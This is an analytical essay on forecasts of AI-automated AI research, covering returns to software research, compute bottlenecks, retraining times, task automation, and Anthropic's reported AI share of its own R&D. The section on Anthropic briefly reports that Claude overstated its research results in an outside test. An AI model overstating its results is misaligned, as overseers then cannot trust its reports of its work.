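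Davidson and Houlden reply that some items on their list, such as escaping the brain's physical constraints, could be worth more than the upper figures they give. That is possible, but all seven figures are guesses. A better reply is that the record covers little more than a decade of work by human researchers, so it is weak evidence about where the limits are.

Effective compute is also harder to interpret at the upper end of the range. Sixteen OOMs beyond 10^28 FLOP is 10^44 FLOP, so the claim is that future software could produce a system as good as today's methods would with 10^44 FLOP. Nobody knows whether today's methods would keep producing better systems with that much more compute.

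At 1.2 SDs per OOM, a lead of 5 SDs requires 4.2 OOMs, which is less than even the low end of the 6 to 16 OOMs that may be available. Artificial superintelligence requires 8.3 OOMs, which would be available over most of that range but not at the low end. On the rank model, software alone would not be enough to reach artificial superintelligence.

Forethought's starting point leaves less room to spare, because it expects the first systems to match top humans at coding but to have worse research judgement. If their judgement only matched the median company researcher's, they would need 2.5 OOMs to reach the best researcher's level, and 6.7 OOMs in total to get 5 SDs beyond it.

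*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that better chip technology could eventually add about 6 OOMs of effective compute, and greater chip production another 5, or 14 if industry captured all the sun's energy. It estimates that better software could add about 13 OOMs, somewhat above the midpoint of the later range. But new chip designs take many months to reach factories and replace the existing stock, and new factories take years to build, so for the first year or so after AI automates its own research, most of the gains would have to come from software.

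## Could AI-run research deliver several orders of magnitude in one year?

With a fixed stock of chips, a company could add OOMs quickly only if AI systems improved software much faster than people do. Aschenbrenner (2024) claims in *Situational Awareness* that they would, and that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, five or more OOMs, into one year. Other forecasters have since modeled the process explicitly. Their central estimates are mostly between three and six OOMs, but they disagree about whether progress would speed up or slow down after AI took over the research.

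### Aschenbrenner's argument

His argument has four steps.

1. AI doesn't need to automate the whole economy to speed up its own progress. It only needs to automate AI research.
2. Once an AI system can do a remote worker's job, a company can run many copies of it. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a condensed version of his report, gives the number as up to 100 million "human-equivalent" researchers after a few more years of growth in computing power, possibly working faster than people.
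3. Human researchers have improved algorithms by about half an OOM a year, so ten years of progress at their pace is five OOMs.
4. The automated workforce could work ten times as fast, and so deliver the five OOMs in one year.

Aschenbrenner compares five OOMs to the increase in scale from GPT-2 to GPT-4, except that this one would start from AI that already matches the best researchers.

The fourth step is the hard one, and it combines two claims. The first is that progress would start out about ten times as fast. That is plausible even if extra researchers get in each other's way so much that doubling their number makes progress only 23% faster, which is the median assumption in a model discussed below. At that rate, going from 1,000 researchers to 100 million, a 100,000-fold increase, would make progress about 30 times as fast.

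The other claim is that progress would stay that fast for a year. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. But better software also lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

### The feedback loop and the returns parameter

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and every two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

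Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Suppose instead that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes one and a half months and the third a little over one. If nothing intervened, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

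The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson express this with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. One doubling of software then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are available to do it, so:

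next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and AI progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. This is called a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In the toy example, r is 0.63 when the number of papers triples and 1.7 when it rises by half.

An r below 1 still allows a lot of progress in the first year. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a 32-fold improvement in about ten months. If r is 3, those four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. So r affects the first few doublings less than it affects how long rapid progress lasts.

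### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the historical growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Most of the estimates Eth and Davidson collected come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
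| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, 4, is the roughest. It comes from dividing the 28% yearly improvement in the median class of algorithms on large problems by the yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7%. For language models, Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested a value at least as high as the one for computer vision.

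These estimates measure efficiency and leave out most gains in capability, so Eth and Davidson raise them to a best guess of 1 to 4. But researchers made this progress while their computers were getting much more powerful, so Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which is newer, estimates the returns from efficiency alone at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the true value is above or below 1.

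### Davidson and Houlden's model

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden turned the loop into a forecast for Forethought. Their model starts from Forethought's threshold of 30 AI copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast. It has three equations:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. R is the research input, which combines AI labour (L) with experiment compute (C). Labour grows in proportion to S, while compute stays fixed. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and α is the importance of labour relative to compute. The other letters are constants that set the units.

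Putting the second and third equations into the first makes the growth rate of software proportional to S^(λα − β). Each doubling of software then multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(β − λα). If p stands for λα, and r for λα/β, this becomes:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Eth and Davidson's simpler formula is the same formula with p set to 1. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is 0.3, which makes the acceleration more gradual. With r at 3, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, compared with 37% less when p is 1.

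They also make r fall by a constant amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software hits its limits. They admit that this could be badly wrong, since returns might collapse long before the limits or hold up until software is within one OOM of them.

#### How large is the initial jump?

Davidson and Houlden compared several ways of estimating how much faster software would improve at the start. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated that such systems would speed up AI progress 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5, which Davidson and Houlden convert into a tenfold speed-up for software. Asking about each source of speed-up separately gave the equivalent of a 28-fold speed-up for software. In another survey, researchers expected to work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies a 21-fold speed-up.

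Their own equations give a 15-fold speedup. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Making each one think 30 times as fast multiplies that by a larger factor, 30^0.5, or 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't cause duplication.

Davidson and Houlden nevertheless chose a median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32. They went lower because they expect weaker AI systems to have made many of the easy improvements by then. Caution also seems right because most of these figures are guesses by people who have never worked with such systems.

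#### From 1.4 to 1.2

For r, they started with the estimate from computer vision and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable researchers | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
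| Researchers can't exploit new, larger scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row affects r the most. If a company doubles its training efficiency, it can train a better model instead of running more copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the better model is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on 2. Without the doubling, the other adjustments would lower r to about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

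They checked the result by counting only reductions in the cost of running a model, and got an r of 1 to 2. But that calculation leaves out the three downward adjustments at the bottom of the table, which reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6, so the check offers little support for an r above 1.

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of the halving times in the two ImageNet studies. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to growing hardware. Much of it could be noise, but the experiments on LSTMs and transformers support a similar adjustment for language models. Forethought's doubling times of 7 months with growing training runs and 13 months without growth give a ratio of 0.54, compared with 0.56 from the ImageNet studies.

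The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which extends a factor of three either side of the median of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden spread their probability evenly over the logarithm of that range, which puts 58% of it above 1. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, so their statement that it would "probably" accelerate follows from the range they chose.

#### Results

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. They report the results in years of total AI progress at recent rates, counting hardware and software together. They assume each has supplied half of recent progress, so they count two years' worth of software progress as one year of total progress.

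In 57% of the runs, software alone produced at least three years of total progress within one year, and in 18% it produced at least ten. For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, and another three to get from there to o3. The chance of getting at least three years of progress within four months was 41%, and the chance of getting at least ten was 12%.

Adding the time needed to train each new model barely changed the results. In another version, the speed-up grew gradually over five years, starting from today's AI. The chance of ten years of progress in one year was higher in that version, at 32%, apparently because Davidson and Houlden also used a higher r and assumed the limits were further away.

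### The median case by hand

The model is simple enough to run by hand. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, or 91 days. An eightfold speed-up reduces this to 11.4 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the next doubling takes 2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.97 times as long, or 11.0 days.

Their median distance to the limits is 11 OOMs, or 36.5 doublings. If we take that estimate at face value, r falls by 1.2/36.5, or 0.033, with each doubling. The first year then goes as follows.

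| Doublings completed | Days elapsed | Current r | Length of next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days |
| 6 | 64 | 1.00 | 10.0 days |
| 12 | 126 | 0.81 | 11.2 days |
| 18 | 206 | 0.61 | 18 days |
| 23 | 334 | 0.44 | 45 days |

Progress hardly accelerates. The doublings shorten from 11.4 days to 10 and then get longer, and most of the year's progress comes from the initial jump. At the old rate of four a year, 23 doublings would have taken almost six years, and they equal just under three years of total progress.

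#### What counts as a doubling

The 23 doublings are equivalent to about 11.5 doublings of effective compute, a factor of roughly 3,000 (3.5 OOMs) rather than eight million. This is because Davidson and Houlden measure software by the number of parallel copies that would be equally useful. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months, and shorten this to 6 months to allow for post-training. They then halve it to 3 months, because they consider a doubling of training efficiency worth about two doublings in the number of copies.

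The same distinction affects the estimated distance to the limits. In a note, Davidson and Houlden convert the 11 OOMs into 11 years of total progress and allow four doublings of effective compute a year, which gives 44 doublings. But if the model counts copies, each of those doublings should count twice, which puts the limits 88 doublings away.

The published results are also possible only if the limits are further away than the note suggests. Ten years of total progress takes 80 software doublings. At four doublings a year, even the most distant limits in the range, 16 years away, allow only 64. No run could then reach ten years of progress, yet 18% did. Doubling the conversion to eight doublings a year puts those limits at 128 doublings and removes the contradiction.

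| Distance to the limits | Doublings in the first year | Years of total progress |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5 doublings | 23 | 2.9 |
| 44 doublings | 26 | 3.2 |
| 88 doublings | 35 | 4.4 |

The median case therefore gives three to four and a half years of progress, depending on this conversion. The initial speed-up affects the total more. With the limits 88 doublings away and the other inputs at their medians, a twofold initial speed-up gives 1.1 years of total progress, and a 32-fold speed-up gives 6.7. Even the fastest initial speed-up gives less than ten years unless r is higher or the limits are further away.

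### Research taste instead of extra copies

AI Futures Project objects that the number of parallel workers is an unnatural unit for this purpose. In its model, research taste is the main driver of progress after AI takes over research. When compute for experiments is limited, more copies and faster coding eventually add little, but a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment.

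The outcome then depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With the median settings from December 2025, AI Futures Project calculates that each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last, a factor of 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1). The 0.315 reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the 0.248 how quickly taste improves. In Eth and Davidson's formula, this corresponds to an r of about 0.8.

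The uncertainty is large, though. In 38% of the project's simulations, better taste alone makes successive doublings shorter. In 17%, they shorten at least as quickly as in the model behind the project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the last.

Much of the difference from Forethought comes from estimates of how much an OOM helps research. In Davidson and Houlden's model, one OOM of training efficiency is equivalent to 6.6 doublings in the number of copies, which makes research about four times as fast. In AI Futures Project's model, one OOM makes each experiment about 1.8 times as valuable. The second figure leaves out the benefit of having more or faster copies, but the gap is still big. Neither figure is well tested, because nobody has yet observed research by AI with better research taste than the best people.

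#### How soon after automated coding?

The project forecasts how long it would take to get from an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff, to artificial superintelligence. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that this would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his overall judgement, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

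These forecasts aren't directly comparable with Forethought's. They include growth in the supply of compute, and the starting system may still have worse research taste than the best people. Their endpoint is also so high that five OOMs of progress in a year could easily fall short of it.

The forecasts moved both earlier and later during 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the project's model, progress tends to be faster after automation if automation comes early, because some of the same settings affect both. Among simulations in which fully superhuman coding arrives in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the *AI 2027* model, about twice the usual share. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the connection is real, because if automation came later, chips would have more time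 to accumulate.

The August update lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the earlier version let new algorithms improve AI systems without allowing time to train new models. The revised version simulates the leading model's training run, which slows progress somewhat. Forethought found almost no effect from a similar change, but its version assumes that training runs get shorter as progress speeds up.

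The higher estimates of research taste in the same update have the opposite effect. If taste per OOM rises in proportion to both of Lifland's new settings and nothing else changes, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last instead of 20%. With Kokotajlo's faster rate of improvement, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. Whether progress accelerates can therefore depend on a modest disagreement about taste.

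### The forecasts in common units

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives a median estimate of six OOMs, all from software, which he equates with about five years of overall progress at 15× a year. He bases such estimates on how much faster AI would do algorithmic research than people did in earlier years, but he doesn't show how he calculated the six OOMs.

Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress also equals five years of total progress, since he attributes half of each year's progress to software. The table converts the other forecasts too. For Forethought, the lower number of OOMs is based on its stated rate of 10× a year for total progress, and the higher number is based on the 16× a year that its three-month doubling time implies.

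| Forecast for one year | Years of total progress | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, median inputs, limits 36.5 doublings away | 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Forethought, median inputs, limits 88 doublings away | 4.4 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Aschenbrenner | 5 | 5 |
| Greenblatt, median | 5 | 6 |
| Lifland's model, 26% chance | 7 to 8 or more | about 8 or more, including compute |
| *AI 2027*, as Forethought converts it | about 9 | 9 to 11 |
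| Forethought, 18% chance | 10 or more | 10 to 12 or more |

Lifland's row is the least certain. It converts the 10 SDs between the best humans and artificial superintelligence into OOMs at Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM, and AI Futures Project considers its own link between research skill and general ability very rough.

On this common scale, Aschenbrenner's forecast is less extreme than it sounds. It is slightly above Forethought's median case with the more distant limits and slightly below Greenblatt's median. A straight line between Forethought's two published probabilities gives about a 46% chance of at least five years of total progress in one year. The true curve probably lies below that line, so 40% to 45% is a fair estimate. Five OOMs is therefore a reasonable central forecast for someone who accepts the model's inputs, but Aschenbrenner presents it with more confidence than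 those inputs justify.

The agreement between these forecasts is also weaker than it looks, because Forethought and *AI 2027* both drew on the same small surveys of AI researchers, and Forethought used Greenblatt's conversion to put *AI 2027*'s forecast on its own scale.

All of the conversions depend on how fast software improves today. If it improves 3.2× a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, gaining five OOMs in a year requires research to go ten times as fast. At 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess, research has to go five times as fast. At the ends of Ho's range, it has to go 17 times as fast (if software improves 2× a year) or three times as fast (if 50×).

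The same uncertainty affects r, because r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers grows at the same rate in both cases, software progress of 10× a year implies an r about twice as high as progress of 3× a year. Part of that increase comes from post-training, which Davidson and Houlden already allow for. But if the faster estimates are right, a company would need a smaller speed-up to reach five OOMs and would be more likely to sustain that speed-up.

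## What could keep software progress from reaching that pace?

Forecasts of three to six OOMs in a year assume that a huge supply of AI labour can keep improving software on a fixed stock of chips. But research also needs experiments, which use chips. Some methods may help only in ever larger training runs, and each new model takes months to train. Until AI can do every research task, people will have to do the rest at human speed.

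### Labour without more experiments

The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. For labour and compute, it is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour helps less and less until output reaches a ceiling. A taxi company with 100 cars has an elasticity close to zero, because once every car is in use, hiring another driver adds no rides.

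The usual formula is:

output = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Here γ is the weight on compute. If both inputs start at 1 and the elasticity is below 1, unlimited labour can raise output only to γ^(1/ρ).

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett apply this idea to AI research in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They think AI-run research would have about an even chance of accelerating on fixed chips if researcher effort were the only input. But they expect experiments and insight to be complements. There was no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two in AI research, so they use the one between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. At that value, they argue, the acceleration would die out in less than one OOM.

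Erdil and Barnett add that researchers have already automated much of their own programming, first with software libraries and more recently with AI tools, and that science hasn't sped up dramatically as a result. They admit that all this evidence is weak and that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or more.

Proponents of the less-than-one-OOM figure don't show how they arrived at it. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) tries to reconstruct the argument by treating output as the speed of software progress and giving labour and compute equal weight. If the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.7, progress is capped at five or six times its present speed, however many AI researchers a company has. Estimates of the elasticity from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the cap anywhere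 from 2 to 100 times the present speed.

To turn a cap on speed into a cap on one year's progress, we also have to allow for improvements getting harder to find. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the growth rate of software falls in proportion to S^(−0.25) as the level of software, S, rises. Suppose research runs at its maximum speed, M times today's, from the first day. With software doubling every three months before the speed-up, a year of progress multiplies S by (1 + 0.69M)^4. Each doubling of effective compute counts as two doublings of software in their model, so:

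OOMs of effective compute in the first year = 2 × log₁₀(1 + 0.69M)

| Elasticity | Maximum speed of software progress | Most OOMs in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 5× | 1.3 |
| 0.83 | 32× | 2.7 |
| 0.87 | 100× | 3.7 |
| 0.91 | 1,000× | 5.7 |
| 1 or more | no maximum | no maximum from this source |

With the manufacturing figure, even unlimited AI labour would deliver only 1.3 OOMs in the first year, which is close to Erdil and Barnett's claim. Five OOMs would require an elasticity of about 0.9. These limits are rough. If improvements got harder to find half as quickly, the limit in the 32-fold row would rise from 2.7 OOMs to 4.3.

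### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated staff numbers, the average wage, the rental price of chips and the amount of compute the company used for research. They then used a regression to estimate how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to chip rental prices.

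Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes them strong substitutes.

In another version of the model, the key input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which Whitfill and Wu measured as research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies still devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute, as companies do when they can't replace an input whose price is rising. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An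 elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

The data don't show which version is right, and the near-zero estimate is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every company and year. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, even though they wanted to estimate how much that number matters. They warn that this version could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

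The baseline estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements. With equal weights, software could still improve more than 300 times as fast as today, or about 4.7 OOMs in the first year by the calculation above.

An elasticity below 1 would be more damaging to forecasts of sustained acceleration. Whitfill and Wu show that progress on fixed chips could then keep accelerating only if each proportional improvement in software made the next one easier to find. They consider that condition fairly implausible, and under it a constant number of human researchers would also produce an explosion.

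### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Davidson gives several reasons why manufacturing is a poor guide. The economic estimates mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by several OOMs. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would get smarter and think faster as well as becoming more numerous. Elasticities tend to be closer to 1 over long periods, perhaps because companies have time to reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

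He also replies that companies need compute to run experiments, and that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. AI researchers could get more from each experiment by catching bugs before it starts and stopping it once the result is clear. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

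However, results in small models can fail to carry over to large ones. Epoch AI's Anson Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI and has described many innovations that looked good in small models but not in large ones. Some ideas also work only at large scale, so a researcher limited to models as weak as GPT-2 might have abandoned reasoning training.

Davidson answers that if near-frontier experiments were essential, software progress should already have slowed, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This argument is less convincing for individual companies in recent years. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If OpenAI kept the same share of its chips on research, it could run at least five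 times as many near-frontier experiments at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023. Software progress seems to have sped up in those years, as we would expect if large experiments matter.

Researchers' guesses suggest a milder constraint. In the survey that Davidson and Houlden used, researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. With equal weights and the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, the formula predicts a 76% slowdown. To match the researchers' 40% at the same elasticity, the weight on compute must fall to about 0.15. The maximum speed then rises from 5 times today's to about 90 times, and the first-year limit rises from 1.3 OOMs to 3.6.

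So the low ceilings depend on the assumption of equal weights as much as on the elasticity. But the 40% figure is a guess about a tenfold cut, while in Forethought's scenario the systems that replace one researcher do 900 times as much thinking on that researcher's share of the chips. Nobody has done research under those conditions.

Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of compute makes little difference until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by about five OOMs. He estimated a 10% to 40% chance of gaining at least five OOMs in under a year without more hardware.

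### Gains that need larger training runs

Even if a company could run unlimited experiments, its progress could slow if its best ideas improve efficiency only in larger training runs. Much of the efficiency gain up to 2023 may have been of this kind, and such gains would run out if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

In his survey of software progress for Epoch AI, Ho argues that models of AI-run research leave this out. He says they attribute past gains to research effort, or to a mix of effort and experiment compute, and so overstate what additional researchers could achieve. Davidson and Houlden partly account for this by cutting their estimate of the returns to research by almost half.

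Ho also thinks those models start from too low a rate of software progress, an error in the opposite direction. After weighing both errors, he considered a software intelligence explosion less likely than before. He still expects automated research to speed up progress, and gives "something like a 15% chance" of five OOMs of software progress in a year. Davidson and Houlden's model, which sets the elasticity at 1, implies a chance of about 40% to 45%.

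Researchers might get around the constraint by finding methods that greatly improve performance at today's scale, including some that look unimpressive in small models, or by finding many smaller improvements that work at any scale. Ho suspects that both are hard, since otherwise people would probably have found them already. That is a reasonable inference about how hard they are to find with the effort people have made so far, but a weaker one about what millions of expert-level AI researchers could find.

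Better data may be more promising, because Ho thinks it explains the progress of 2025 more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. If AI systems can keep building better training environments for their successors, the largest training run may not have to grow for progress to continue. However, some improvements in data could also depend on scale, and nobody has measured how much progress better data could bring.

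A company with a fixed stock of chips could also make its largest training run bigger by moving chips over from serving customers and running experiments. But it can do this only once, and it would have fewer chips left for experiments.

### Months of training for each model

An AI researcher that finds a better training method doesn't benefit from it until somebody uses it to train a new model. If training takes three months, a company can train only four successive generations a year, however quickly its researchers work.

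Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose a training run takes two months and software becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. It could also make progress between full runs by improving prompts, tools and shorter forms of post-training.

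Davidson and Houlden included retraining in a variant of their model. Each time software progress doubles in speed, training runs have to become half as long, and the company gives up one doubling of software to shorten them. In a typical accelerating case, software has to double about five times before its pace doubles, or six times when retraining is included.

| Progress within one year | Without retraining | With retraining |
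|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 17% | 19% |

The differences are too small to matter. Retraining can even soften the slowdown slightly, because a company can lengthen its training runs again once progress slows.

The variant covers only changes in speed after AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden say they allowed for retraining separately when they chose the size of the initial jump, but they don't show how much they subtracted. If progress becomes eight times as fast and training has to keep up, a 90-day run must shrink to 11 days. On the same chips, that cuts training compute by a factor of eight, or 0.9 OOMs. This loss happens only once, but it is a large part of a year's progress if the total is three OOMs.

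Shorter runs also make the scale problem worse. If the new methods work best with a lot of training compute, a company that shortens its runs loses some of the methods' benefit. So the time training takes probably wouldn't stop rapid progress by itself, but combined with the methods' dependence on scale, it could slow progress considerably.

### Research tasks that AI can't do

The models so far start when AI can do all of the research. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, asks what happens while people still do part of it. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) divides AI research into many tasks, all of which contribute to progress. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of compute used to run it.

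Progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks sooner, but research is still held up by the tasks people have to do. In Tadepalli's main case, research with unlimited AI labour could be at most about six times as productive as human research if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks, and research is still limited by the labour that people and AI systems can supply together.

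Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research effort, which has to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_E / g_R

capability returns = (k × s × g_H) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The three g terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for efficiency (E), research staff (R) and METR's time horizon (H). The term s is the share of time-horizon growth that comes from software, σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and k describes how research work is spread across short and long tasks. At the baseline value of k, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

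| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency on a fixed task | 2.5× a year | 1.5× to 7.5× |
| Research staff | 2.4× a year | 1.9× to 3.2× |
| Time horizon | 6.9× a year | 4.8× to 10.6× |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth, s | 46% | 31% to 71% |
| Spread of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The baseline efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold. The capability returns are well above it at 3.45, but that estimate relies on weak data. Tadepalli estimated k from tasks that METR had timed people doing, and only 15 of those tasks took longer than four hours. With all the uncertainties included, the 95% interval for capability returns is 0.60 to 8.22, so this condition could fail too.

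Tadepalli then drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency is therefore more likely to be the bottleneck, and its returns were lower than capability's in 80% of draws.

The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions, not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Tadepalli chose the input ranges to span the published evidence, and other reasonable choices would change the figure. The data also describe past AI development and come from different periods. For example, the staff growth data cover the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

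Of the six inputs, the rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether both conditions hold. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for the other five together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

The baseline for that rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a little over 3× a year, which is based on the price of using AI. The rest is divided equally among three others: the older estimates for language models and for image recognition, and an estimate of the past gains that didn't depend on scale, which were only 2.6-fold in eleven years. Leaving out this last estimate raises the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26, while using it alone lowers them to about 0.1, far too low for acceleration.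 The dispute over training scale therefore affects Tadepalli's answer, even though the model doesn't include training compute.

It also excludes experiment compute and assumes that AI never takes over research completely. An AI with better research judgement than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on tasks that AI already does, which may understate its potential contribution. Leaving out experiment compute has the opposite effect. Tadepalli reports an alternative measure of research inputs that includes it and grows about 3.2× a year, compared with 2.4× for staff alone. With that measure, the efficiency returns fall to 0.8, and progress on fixed chips eventually slows.

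## Is AI already speeding up software progress?

AI companies already use AI heavily in their own research, so forecasters can now draw on evidence from existing systems as well as models of future ones. The amount of work that AI does has risen enormously in 2026, but the rate of progress has risen much less. One outside investigation of Anthropic estimated that the rate had roughly doubled, though most of the evidence behind that estimate is secret.

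### How much of the work AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had taken over each piece of work. This is a weakness because a newer model might rate the same work more generously, and Claude has overstated its research results in at least one outside test.

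Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, while everything else stays the same. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A more than 26-fold rise in AI's share of the work would have sped up the researchers by only about a third. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to check what Claude does.

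The figures for code measure the rate of progress even less directly. Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In its October securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September above 90% and reported that its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

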